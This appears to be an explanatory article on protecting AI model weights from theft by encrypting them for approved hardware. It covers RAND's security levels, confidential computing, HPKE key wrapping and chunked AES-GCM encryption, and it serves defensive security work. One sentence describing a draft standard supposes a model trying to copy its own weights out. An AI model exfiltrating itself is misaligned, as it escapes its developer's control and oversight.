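# Encrypting AI model weights for authorised hardware: protection against theft and its limits

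## What is being protected, and from whom

Encrypting an AI model for authorised hardware means scrambling the model's files so that only machines its developer has approved can unscramble and run them. This is useful because developers also run models on computers they do not own, where the only protection against copying may be a contract. The cryptography is mostly old and well understood. The difficulty is that the approved machine must work with the unscrambled files continuously and at full speed, and may be in a building controlled by someone who wants to copy them.

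The files hold the model's *weights*. A large language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and training sets them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

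A thief who has the weights needs only two more things: the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the operations, and enough computing power for inference, which is the running of a finished model. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief therefore avoids the very high cost of making the model and can run a copy as good as the original for very little money.

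The developer also cannot supervise how a stolen copy is used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, points out that anyone holding a stolen model can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The developer cannot recall the copy either. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

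Developers rarely publish the size of their best models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a range of hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters (individual weights) for the largest models. The example from here on is a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The developer sends the resulting one terabyte (1 TB) of weights to 100 servers outside its own buildings.

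A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits, which halves the file, and in some architectures a quarter of the weights might carry the dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advised defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one, or about 100 GB in this example. A well-run data centre can still make 100 GB hard to steal by limiting how fast data leaves. One of RAND's suggested interfaces lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, so the theft would take 28 years. A developer gives up this defence if it delivers the complete file to 100 outside servers.

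### Why weights leave the developer's buildings

Most of the reasons for running a model on someone else's hardware are commercial. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three places where an owner might run a model while wanting to keep it secret from the host: cloud companies that rent out computers, "edge" providers whose machines are close to users and so answer faster, and customers' own premises or private clouds.

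The customers' premises are the hardest of these places to protect, and demand for them seems to be growing. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported in September that customers are asking AI labs to hand over frontier models to run on infrastructure the customers control, including sovereign clouds, which stay within one country's legal borders. She names no labs or customers, so the scale is hard to judge. She describes a draft standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves it meets the builder's conditions. An OPAQUE executive told her that it "protects the model from the customer", which reverses the usual sales pitch for such technology.

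Customers also include governments. In a security statement for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises partner nations deployments with "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptographic safeguards. It reserves the right not to deploy some advanced models abroad, because their risks may not suit certain deployment environments, and undertakes to review each new deployment first.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published on its security blog in September 2026, is the fullest public description of the customer-owned case. Customers choose edge AI for cost, a wider choice of models, sovereignty or speed, or because the site has to work offline. The provider's model then runs on a machine that the customer owns and operates, and attackers may have physical access to it. If the site is offline, the provider also cannot monitor the model live or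 revoke access remotely. Microsoft distinguishes at-rest theft, in which attackers take stored files and keys, from runtime theft, in which they take decrypted weights from a compromised process.

### What encryption covers

Encryption turns readable data, or *plaintext*, into *ciphertext*, which is unreadable without a key. *Symmetric* encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast enough for terabytes of data, but the sender and recipient need a way to share the key. *Public-key* encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This is much slower, so in practice it is used to protect something short, such as a symmetric key.

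Engineers describe data by where it is when it is attacked. Data *at rest* is on a disk, data *in transit* is moving over a network, and data *in use* is in the memory and processors of a machine that is computing with it. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states, but it can't readily protect weights in use, because inference needs their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too inefficient for large language models, as did Shah and colleagues. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights at some point.

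The usual response is to decrypt the weights only inside special hardware. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read its contents. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, identifying the hardware and the software it has loaded. The industry calls computing in an attested TEE *confidential computing*.

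### Who might steal the weights

A network eavesdropper can record the terabyte of weights on its way to the servers, and a thief of disks or storage accounts can take it after it arrives. Both get only ciphertext if the key is stored elsewhere and they can't reach an unencrypted copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the routes around a security system, and a single unencrypted copy on a researcher's server defeats careful encryption everywhere else.

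The cloud operator is in a better position to steal the weights, since its staff administer the machine on which they must be decrypted. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI asked for protection against unauthorised cloud engineers and datacentre technicians, and against outsiders who abuse their credentials or induce them to help. A single technician is enough to create this threat, even if the operator itself is honest.

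A customer who holds the machine has all the access a cloud operator has, with more privacy. He can open the case and attach instruments to the circuit boards without anyone from the developer seeing him. Because he also has a legitimate reason to keep the model running, the developer cannot treat decryption on his premises as a sign of theft.

Insiders at the developer do not need access to a customer's machine to steal the weights. They may have access to the original weights, control the keys, or approve the software that receives the keys. RAND asked its experts to estimate how often various attacks would succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. For bribery, they gave the most capable criminal and industrial-espionage groups a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting help that advances a theft, and the top state operations more than 80 percent. These are rough averages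 of opinion, but the risk would still be worrying even if the estimates were somewhat too high.

The last potential attacker is an ordinary user of the model's interface, who has no access to the weight file. Shah and colleagues cite work in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of the architecture by querying a model over time. They also discuss distillation, in which a new model is trained on the answers of an old one. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent these attacks, because they use the answers that the service is meant to give. It is unclear how far such attacks can go against a frontier model, and RAND's experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain.

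### RAND's five security levels

How dangerous or valuable a model is determines which of these people its developer must stop. RAND's report gives the field a common scale for that decision, with five security levels defined by the strength of the attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers also interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights.

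| Level | Attacker | Selected measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keys in a key management system; encrypted transport |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | A few central stores; staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
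| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights |

SL4 is the first level to include confidential computing, under three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack, but RAND noted that in 2024 TEEs on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) did not. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there. The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's response and nothing else.

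The example of 100 outside servers does not fit these conditions well. A developer that encrypts one file for all of them will normally make the key itself and then pass it to each TEE, which does not match RAND's second condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are less strict and accept a key held by an outside service, as long as that service releases it only to a TEE whose attestation it has checked. RAND's rule that third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected setup around them is harder to satisfy. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 storage requirements, and a server in a customer's own basement would seem to fail them however good the encryption is.

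Under SL5, the developer can either keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave each month, or store them in a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and certificate authorities use existing modules to hold secret keys. The new kind would run and fine-tune the model inside a tamperproof case and would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND expected all production use at this level, including use on customers' premises, to rely on these new modules. It knew of none in existence and concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

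The experts disagreed sharply about whether defences could stop the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But the experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, although RAND described it as not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

### From proposal to draft standard

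OpenAI had made the same proposal in public on 3 May 2024. Its statement noted that weights have to be online to be useful. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep its secret key offline, but a developer cannot do that with the weights of a model that answers the public. The first of OpenAI's six proposed measures was "trusted computing for AI accelerators" (GPUs and similar chips). Each accelerator would be able to prove that it was genuine, and weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto it. Each would also have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt a model for particular chips and make it "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties".

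That last idea is the scheme in outline, but in 2024 it was still an aspiration. OpenAI called the technology nascent and warned that the GPU versions would have flaws, as the CPU versions had. Its later job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a core team for key management, hardware enclaves and confidential computation on GPUs.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind took up the idea, presenting "encrypted processing" as a further layer of defence against attackers and insiders who have already got past access controls and hardened servers. They named existing products that supported it, including AMD and Intel products for CPUs and Nvidia's H100 GPU. They thought it would be easier to start with inference, because protecting training this way would require larger changes to infrastructure and make debugging harder.

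*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the nearest thing to a successor to RAND's top level. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, and it counts a model that tries to copy itself out as another kind of insider. Under its design, data is decrypted only inside the accelerator, so the surrounding server never has access to the unencrypted weights. Current chips fall short of this because Nvidia's Blackwell generation still depends on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and manufacturers do not promise resistance to physical attacks. The draft also covers only development and internal use on networks with no outside connection, so hardware on customers'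 premises has no standard at this level. RAND has meanwhile extended its five levels to the protection of algorithmic know-how.

Much of the hardware therefore remains a research and engineering goal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights, much like the one RAND had described two years earlier, ranked eighth.

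## Encrypting a key to one machine

A developer that sends a terabyte of encrypted weights to an approved server also has to send the *data key*, the random symmetric key, typically 32 bytes long, that decrypts them. Because anyone with both the key and the encrypted weights can decrypt the model, the developer also encrypts, or *wraps*, the key so that only that server can recover it. The usual schemes for this are the Elliptic Curve Integrated Encryption Scheme (ECIES) and its modern relative, Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE).

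Both can encrypt a message of any length, but *SEC 1* predicted that most users would send only a key this way. This 2009 standard, from an industry consortium called the Standards for Efficient Cryptography Group (SECG), specifies ECIES in full.

### ECIES step by step

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a very large but finite set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. All users share the same curve and published starting point, G. Adding d copies of G gives another point, dG. A computer can find dG in a fraction of a second even when d is 77 digits long, but nobody has a practical way to work back from dG to d on an ordinary computer.

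The receiving server picks a random number d as its private key and publishes the point Q = dG as its public key. To wrap a data key for that server, the developer's machine has to:

1. Pick a new random number r and calculate R = rG. The pair r and R is the *sender's ephemeral key*, which serves for a single encryption.
2. Multiply the server's public key by r to get the shared point rQ.
3. Put the horizontal coordinate of rQ through a *key derivation function* (KDF), which turns it into two symmetric keys.
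4. Encrypt the data key with one of these symmetric keys, and use the other to compute a *tag* over the result. A tag is a short check value that nobody can produce without the key.
5. Send R, the encrypted data key and the tag.

The server checks that R is a point on the curve, then multiplies it by d. This gives the shared point, because dR = d(rG) = r(dG) = rQ. The server derives the same two symmetric keys and decrypts the data key only if the tag matches. An eavesdropper sees Q, R and the ciphertext, but needs either d or r to find the shared point.

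The number r is therefore as sensitive as d, though only for one message. Anyone who learns r can calculate rQ from the public key and open the package without access to the server, so the developer's machine should erase r as soon as it has finished using it. r must also be unpredictable. In *Hybrid Public Key Encryption*, the 2022 specification of HPKE, Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues warn that a broken or subverted random number generator can completely destroy confidentiality in HPKE's basic mode. As a precaution, they suggest mixing a securely generated long-term secret into the random numbers.

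### A toy example

The same steps work with ordinary whole numbers, which are easier to check by hand. Instead of adding G to itself d times, the server raises a base number to the power d and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, the modulus. Here the modulus is 23 and the base is 5.

| Quantity | On an elliptic curve | With small numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Server's private key | d | 6 |
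| Server's public key | Q = dG | 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 |
| Sender's ephemeral private key | r | 15 |
| Sender's ephemeral public key | R = rG | 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 |
| Shared value, as the sender finds it | rQ | 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2 |
| Shared value, as the server finds it | dR | 19⁶ mod 23 = 2 |

For instance, 5⁶ is 15,625, which is 8 more than a multiple of 23. Both sides compute 2 without sending it, and the KDF then derives symmetric keys from it.

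A thief who sees the 8 can find d in six attempts by raising 5 to one power after another until he gets 8. This example has only 22 possible private keys, whereas P-256, one of the curves that HPKE supports, has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. The best general attack known takes roughly the square root of that number of steps, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A conventional computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years, though a large quantum computer could be far faster. Faster attacks exist on the whole-number version, so its modulus has to be thousands of bits long to give the same protection as a 256-bit curve, which is the main reason for using curves.

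### From ElGamal to ECIES

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the exchange used in the toy example, which lets two people agree on a secret over an open line. Taher ElGamal turned it into an encryption method in the 1980s by multiplying the message by the shared value. *DHIES* (Abdalla, Bellare and Rogaway, 2001) describes a scheme meant to be more secure than ElGamal's but no slower. ECIES is the same scheme on an elliptic curve.

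ElGamal's method had several faults. The message had to be an element of the mathematical group, but people want to encrypt strings of bits. In some groups, the ciphertext revealed part of the message. The method was also *malleable*, meaning someone who intercepted a ciphertext could change it into a valid encryption of a related message without being able to read either message.

DHIES fixes this by hashing the shared value into two keys instead of applying it directly to the message. The sender uses one key for an ordinary symmetric cipher and the other for a tag, and a recipient who checks the tag will reject an altered ciphertext. Encryption still takes two exponentiations (the power-raising operation in the table) and decryption takes one, as with ElGamal. A rival scheme by Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup had a proof based on a better-known assumption, but encryption took five exponentiations.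 Abdalla and colleagues thought that even doubling ElGamal's computation was enough to put some practitioners off, so they kept the faster scheme and looked for assumptions that would justify it.

Four standards bodies adopted incompatible versions of ECIES between 2001 and 2009. Shoup (2001), in *A Proposal for an ISO Standard for Public Key Encryption*, reported that ECIES was malleable in certain modes of operation. Barnes and colleagues later complained of outdated components, missing security proofs, and missing test vectors (worked examples that programmers use to check their code).

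### What HPKE changed

HPKE keeps the core of ECIES and specifies the rest precisely enough that two teams working separately should produce compatible software. It has three parts, and a user can replace any one without redesigning the others.

The *key encapsulation mechanism* (KEM) does the public-key work. It generates a new secret together with an *encapsulation*, from which only the holder of the private key can work out the same secret. In the elliptic-curve version, the encapsulation is R. In older hybrid schemes, the sender instead chose a symmetric key and encrypted it with the recipient's public key.

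The key derivation function is HKDF, which works in two stages. The first condenses the shared value into a short key that looks uniformly random. This step matters because an encoded curve point, although unpredictable, is not spread evenly over all possible byte strings. The second stage expands the short key into the key material the cipher needs. Both sides can also feed in other facts they know, such as the model version, and decryption will fail if their facts differ.

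The third part, *authenticated encryption with associated data* (AEAD), combines the cipher and the tag in one algorithm. Barnes and colleagues offer a choice of AES-GCM, with two key lengths, or ChaCha20-Poly1305. "Associated data" is extra information that the tag protects from changes but the cipher does not hide.

The scheme now uses two symmetric keys. The key derived by the KDF encrypts the data key, and the data key encrypts the weights. With X25519, another of the supported curves, the developer sends each server 32 bytes for R, 32 for the encrypted data key and 16 for the tag, a total of 80 bytes.

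HPKE also prevents a kind of malleability by feeding R and Q into the KDF along with the shared value. In the toy example, if somebody changes R from 19 to 4 in transit, the server still gets 2, because 4⁶ is 4,096, which is 2 more than a multiple of 23. Two different packages would then open to the same data key. This can happen because the toy group has 22 elements, and 22 is not prime. Abdalla and colleagues call a group of prime size "extremely important" for this reason, and say that anyone using another kind should feed R into the hash. Curves of prime size can still have a mild version of the problem, since a point and its mirror image share a horizontal coordinate. This does little practical harm, because the recipient gets the right message either way, but it breaks the formal definition of security.

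The "hybrid" in HPKE means that it combines public-key and symmetric encryption. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* instead uses the word for running several key exchanges together, so that a connection stays safe even if all but one of them fail.

### Is HPKE a standard?

Important protocols already use HPKE, including one for encrypted group messaging (MLS) and one that encrypts the opening message of a secure web connection (TLS Encrypted ClientHello). But its 2022 specification, RFC 9180, came from the research arm of the internet's standards organisations and has only "Informational" status. This has caused some confusion about whether HPKE is usable, especially among other standards bodies, according to a working group charter in *HPKE Publication, Kept Efficient (hpke) Internet Drafts* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards.

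*Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) is a draft replacement for RFC 9180, which has the same title. If the IETF approves the draft, it will become a Proposed Standard and make RFC 9180 obsolete. The latest version is dated 6 July 2026, and on 3 August it was waiting for the responsible IETF official's go-ahead. The draft is meant to be backwards-compatible, so any function that appears in both documents should behave identically. A developer that builds on the basic mode of RFC 9180 today should therefore have little to change.

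### The security claim as a game

Barnes and colleagues state that HPKE is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, under classical assumptions about its parts. The full name of the property is *indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*, or IND-CCA2. Cryptographers define it by an imaginary game between an attacker and a referee. In the version that Abdalla and colleagues use, the game goes like this:

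1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts he likes. The referee decrypts each one and returns the message, or reports that the ciphertext is invalid.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, for example two data keys. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result, known as the challenge.
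4. The attacker can go on submitting ciphertexts and can base each one on everything he has seen so far. He can even submit altered copies of the challenge, but not the challenge itself.
5. The attacker says which of the two messages the challenge contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. An attacker's *advantage* is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so blind guessing gives 0 and winning every time gives 1. Winning 51 percent of the time gives an advantage of 0.02, which would already be a serious failure of the scheme. A scheme is IND-CCA2 secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get more than a negligible advantage.

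Assuming that the attacker can have almost anything decrypted is more realistic than it may seem, because real systems can give similar help by accident. A server that reports whether a package opened correctly reveals a little about its contents. Abdalla and colleagues mention Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on a widely used RSA encryption format, which worked this way and led to an attack on SSL 3.0, then a common protocol for securing web connections.

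ElGamal's method is malleable, so an attacker can win the game by altering the challenge and using the referee's answer to work out the original message. With DHIES, the attacker cannot make a valid tag for an altered challenge, so the referee tells him only that it is invalid.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

Nobody has proved HPKE secure outright. The proofs are *reductions*, which show how to convert any attacker who wins the game into one who breaks a component. For DHIES, Abdalla and colleagues obtained this bound:

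advantage against DHIES ≤ advantage against the cipher + 2 × advantage against the Diffie–Hellman assumption + 2 × advantage against the tag

If no attacker with a given amount of time can get an advantage of more than one in a trillion against any of the three components, then no such attacker can get an advantage of more than five in a trillion against the whole scheme.

The cipher and the tag need only ordinary properties. The Diffie–Hellman term is debatable because Abdalla and colleagues had to introduce a new assumption for it, *oracle Diffie–Hellman*. Under this assumption, an attacker who sees Q and R cannot tell the hash of the shared value from a random string, even if he can ask for the hash of dX for any X he chooses except R.

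This is uncomfortably close to assuming what one wants to prove. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that cryptographers often believe a method is good without knowing how to prove it from standard assumptions. They offered some support for the new assumption by showing that it follows from a simpler one if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function. They also proved that no efficient attack on the simpler assumption can use only the basic operations of the group. This excludes a large class of attacks, but not all of them.

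Security proofs for HPKE start by treating its parts separately. *A Drop-in KEM Replacement for Client Signatures in Post-Quantum SSH* (2026) describes the game used for the KEM, in which the attacker receives an encapsulation and a key and must tell whether the key is the real secret or an unrelated random one. *Code-based Key Encapsulation from McEliece's Cryptosystem* (2017) restates the general theorem that, when a KEM is combined with a symmetric cipher, the attacker's advantage against the combination is at most the sum of his advantages against the two parts. HPKE does not fit this theorem exactly, because it inserts the KDF between the KEM and the cipher.

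An analysis by Benjamin Lipp, one of the authors of HPKE, covers the real design under four assumptions:

- An attacker cannot calculate the shared point from Q and R, even with the help of an oracle that recognises correct answers. This is the *gap Diffie–Hellman* assumption.
- The first stage of the KDF behaves like a random function.
- The output of the second stage looks random to anyone without its key.
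- The AEAD keeps messages secret, and nobody without the key can forge a ciphertext.

Barnes and colleagues describe Lipp's analysis as preliminary, and their 2026 draft still lists a detailed analysis of the basic mode as future work. Although the basic mode is the simplest, the more detailed studies so far deal with other modes. The gap probably matters less for model weights than for other uses, because Lipp considered a sender who encrypts a single message, as a developer does when wrapping one data key for one server.

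### What the claim means for a thief with only ciphertext

An eavesdropper who records the whole delivery has a terabyte of encrypted weights, the 80-byte package, the server's public key and the published specification. His task is harder than that of the attacker in the game. The attacker knows that the challenge contains one of two data keys he chose himself and still cannot tell which better than by chance, whereas the eavesdropper has to find one key among 2²⁵⁶ equally likely ones. Sending altered packages to the server and watching how it responds does not help him, since the game already lets the attacker do this.

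If the assumptions hold, an attacker has to find a weakness in the encryption of the weights file itself, or get d, r, the data key or the weights from a machine or a person. The proofs also assume an idealised server that reveals only the results of its decryptions, so they do not cover faulty software or a processor whose timing or power use reveals d.

### What the claim leaves out

In its basic mode, HPKE does not prove who sent a message. A valid authentication tag shows only that whoever made the ciphertext knew the derived key and that nobody has altered the ciphertext since. Anyone with the server's public key can pick their own r and make a valid package. This does not help them steal weights, because making a package reveals nothing about the developer's package. But they could send the server their own data key and a matching file, and the server could not tell from HPKE alone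 that the file was not the developer's model.

RFC 9180 included modes that prove the sender holds a particular private key, but someone who steals the recipient's private key can forge messages to that recipient that appear to come from the sender. The 2026 draft removes these modes. The IETF's *HPKE Publication, Kept Efficient (hpke)* lists a separate draft on authenticated modes, dated May 2026. The remaining mode for authenticating the sender requires a secret of at least 32 random bytes that sender and recipient already share, which the developer would first have to get safely to each server. A digital signature is probably simpler. Barnes and colleagues suggest signing the encapsulation and the ciphertext together to protect against the forgery problem, and a server that knows the developer's public signing key could check the signature before loading anything.

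HPKE does not hide the length of a message either, which is why the two messages in the game must be equally long. This is harmless for a data key, which everyone knows is 32 bytes. The length of a weights file encrypted with the same kind of cipher reveals more. The AEADs in HPKE add only 16 bytes to each message, so an eavesdropper who sees a terabyte transferred can estimate that the model has about a trillion parameters, if each takes one byte. Developers who want to keep that number secret can add padding.

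A more serious gap is that the game assumes the developer has the right public key, which in practice the developer has to obtain. SECG requires the sender to obtain Q "in an authentic manner" and to check that it is valid, but the validity check shows only that Q is a possible public key, not whose it is. If an attacker substitutes his own key, the developer will wrap the data key for the attacker without any step failing. A cloud operator or customer who passes on the server's public key is well placed to do this, so the developer needs separate proof, normally from attestation, that the key belongs to approved hardware.

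The claim also doesn't cover anything that happens after the intended server decrypts the package. In the game, the attacker may not submit the challenge itself for decryption, because he would win at once. But a customer with the server in his own building can give it the developer's original package, and the server will recover the data key, as it is supposed to. Only the server's own hardware and software then keep the key from the customer. He can resubmit the package for as long as the server keeps d, because HPKE has almost no protection against *replay*, the resending of an old message. Anyone who later steals d can also open earlier packages, since HPKE lacks forward secrecy on the recipient's side.

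## Encrypting a very large file for many machines

*Envelope encryption* lets a developer encrypt the weights only once, however many servers need them. The developer encrypts the weights under a random data key and then wraps that key separately for each server. All the servers download the same encrypted file, and each also gets its own 80-byte package containing the wrapped key. If the developer instead used HPKE to encrypt the terabyte of weights directly for 100 servers, they would have to encrypt it 100 times and store 100 TB of ciphertext, because each server has a different key.

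In IETF's *Use of HPKE in JWE* (2026), a draft for a common web format for encrypted data, one data key encrypts the content, and each recipient gets a separately encrypted copy of that key. In cloud systems, the developer often encrypts the data key under a second symmetric key, which stays inside a key management service. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that service decrypts the data key and encrypts it again for the approved server.

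Envelope encryption also changes how much data a thief has to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept less secure storage for the encrypted weights, such as ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can read them without the key. However, a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights needs only the 32-byte key. RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data would delay a thief of the weights for decades, but the key could get out in under a second.

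### How many data keys?

The simplest choice is to use one data key for all 100 servers. A thief then needs to get the key from only one of them, and the developer can't tell from a leaked key which server it came from.

The alternatives use more keys. The table assumes that the 100 servers belong to ten customers with ten servers each.

| Data keys | Ciphertext to store | What one leaked data key opens |
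|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 1 TB | The whole model, in any copy of the file |
| One per tensor | 1 TB | One tensor |
| One per customer | 10 TB | The whole model, in that customer's file |
| One per machine | 100 TB | The whole model, in that machine's file |

Using a separate key for each customer or machine adds limited protection because every encrypted file contains the same weights. A thief with one customer's file and key has the whole model, even if all the other keys are still secret. Separate keys do let the developer identify which customer's key leaked, and a leaked key can't decrypt another customer's file. These benefits may justify storing ten encrypted copies of a 1 TB model, which take up 10 TB, but the benefit of storing a hundred copies, or 100 TB, is less clear.

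A *tensor* is a block of numbers in the model, usually one weight matrix, and a large model has hundreds of them. If each tensor is encrypted with its own key, a leaked tensor key exposes only that tensor. But a server needs all the tensors to run the model, so it must have either all their keys or a master key that unwraps them. A thief who gets the master key can decrypt the whole model. The main advantage of tensor keys is that software can decrypt only the parts it needs.

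### A different model for each user

Separate keys limit the damage much more when each one protects a different model. Anastasiia Voitova, a security engineer who publishes as vixentael, describes such a case in her talk *Cryptographic protection of ML models*. The makers of a popular app wanted to run their models on users' phones to reduce the load on their servers. Their server generated an individual model for each user and delivered it in four steps:

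1. The app makes a key pair and sends the public key to the server.
2. The server makes a key pair for this delivery and combines its private key with the app's public key to get a shared key.
3. The server encrypts the model under a random data key, and the data key under the shared key, using AES-256-GCM both times.
4. The server sends the encrypted model, the encrypted data key and its own public key. The app works out the same shared key, then decrypts the data key and the model.

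Voitova calls the scheme "HPKE-like", and the server's key pair has the same role as the sender's ephemeral key in ECIES. Because the server makes a new pair for each delivery, the company does not have to manage long-lived keys and certificates. The app can do the same, or the company can store the app's public key to recognise the phone.

In her risk assessment, losing one model "is not a problem", but losing many is, so the company had to stop anyone from collecting many. Download links expired within minutes, the server deleted stored models every hour, and an anti-fraud system limited suspicious users and blocked malicious ones. These measures were necessary because encryption could not fully protect a model on the phone. CoreML, Apple's software for running models, can only load a model from a plaintext file. The developers could keep some layers encrypted until just before use, but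 the phone's graphics processor had too little cache memory for a normal cipher, so they could only obfuscate the weights there.

A frontier developer can't easily copy this approach. Versions tuned for different customers would still have nearly all the same capabilities, so losing one would be about as bad as losing the original.

### Why one message is too small

AES-GCM, the usual AEAD for large files, cannot encrypt a terabyte as a single message. AES works on 16-byte blocks. GCM applies it to successive counter values to produce a *keystream*, a string of random-looking bytes as long as the message, and combines this with the plaintext. The counter has 32 bits, and GCM leaves 2³² − 2 of its values for data. One message can therefore hold at most (2³² − 2) × 16 = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB, before the keystream would start to repeat.

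Published specifications differ by one byte on the maximum length of a GCM message. The July 2026 draft by Barnes and colleagues gives it as 2³⁶ − 31 bytes, as does RFC 5116, the 2008 specification of AEADs. In *RFC Errata*, Smith (2017) reported that figure as an error. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the US standard for GCM, allows 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, which agrees with the counter arithmetic. The alternative cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305, has a limit of about 275 GB, which is also too small.

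The developer therefore cuts the file into chunks and encrypts each one as a separate message. Fifteen chunks would be enough to respect the limit. But a server should not use any part of a chunk until it has read all of it and checked the tag, so smaller chunks are more convenient. Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)*, part of the documentation for its Tink encryption library, recommends a 1 MB setting for most uses. With chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes), the example works out as follows:

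| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Same length as the plaintext | 1,000,000,000,000 bytes |
| Chunks | 10¹² ÷ 67,108,864, rounded up | 14,902 |
| Tags | 14,902 × 16 bytes | 238,432 bytes |
| Wrapped data keys | 100 × (32 + 32 + 16) bytes | 8,000 bytes |

The last chunk is only about 10.8 MB. For a terabyte file, the tags and wrapped keys together add about a quarter of a megabyte. The wrapped keys take 8 KB with X25519 and 11.3 KB with P-256, because P-256 has a 65-byte encapsulation. With 1 MiB chunks, the tags would take about 15 MB, which is still negligible.

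### Nonces and worn-out keys

Each chunk also needs a *nonce*, a 12-byte number that gives it a different keystream. The nonce need not be secret, but the developer must never use it twice with the same key. Two chunks with the same key and nonce have the same keystream, so anyone with both ciphertexts can cancel it out and learn how the plaintexts differ. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2026) warns that nonce reuse in AES-GCM has serious consequences for confidentiality and integrity. It recommends generating nonces from a counter, or choosing a more tolerant algorithm such as AES-GCM-SIV if repeats are hard to rule out.

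In the example, the developer can number the chunks from 0 to 14,901. Starting again from 0 for the next version of the model is dangerous if the developer keeps the old data key, because every nonce repeats. Using a new data key for each version prevents this.

A key also wears out gradually even if no nonce repeats. Günther gives this bound on an attacker's chance of telling AES-GCM ciphertext from random data:

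advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² ÷ 2¹²⁹

Here s is the total number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of messages. In the example, s is 62.5 billion and q is 14,902, so the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 2⁻⁵⁷. An attacker who succeeded would still not have the weights. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, aims for less than 2⁻⁶⁰, and at that level one key can protect only about 389 GB. To get the same margin, a developer would have to divide the file among several data keys, for which Günther provides separate formulas.

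NIST, the US standards agency, announced in March 2024 that it would revise the GCM standard. It has since asked for comments on variants for the highest-throughput applications, including one built on a cipher with 256-bit blocks. Larger blocks would let one key safely encrypt considerably more data.

### Keeping the chunks in order

A tag on a chunk shows that the chunk is intact, but not necessarily that it is in the right place. Someone who controls the storage could reorder the chunks, drop some, or replace one with the corresponding chunk from an older version. The server might then load a model that nobody had tested, although the attacker still could not read the weights.

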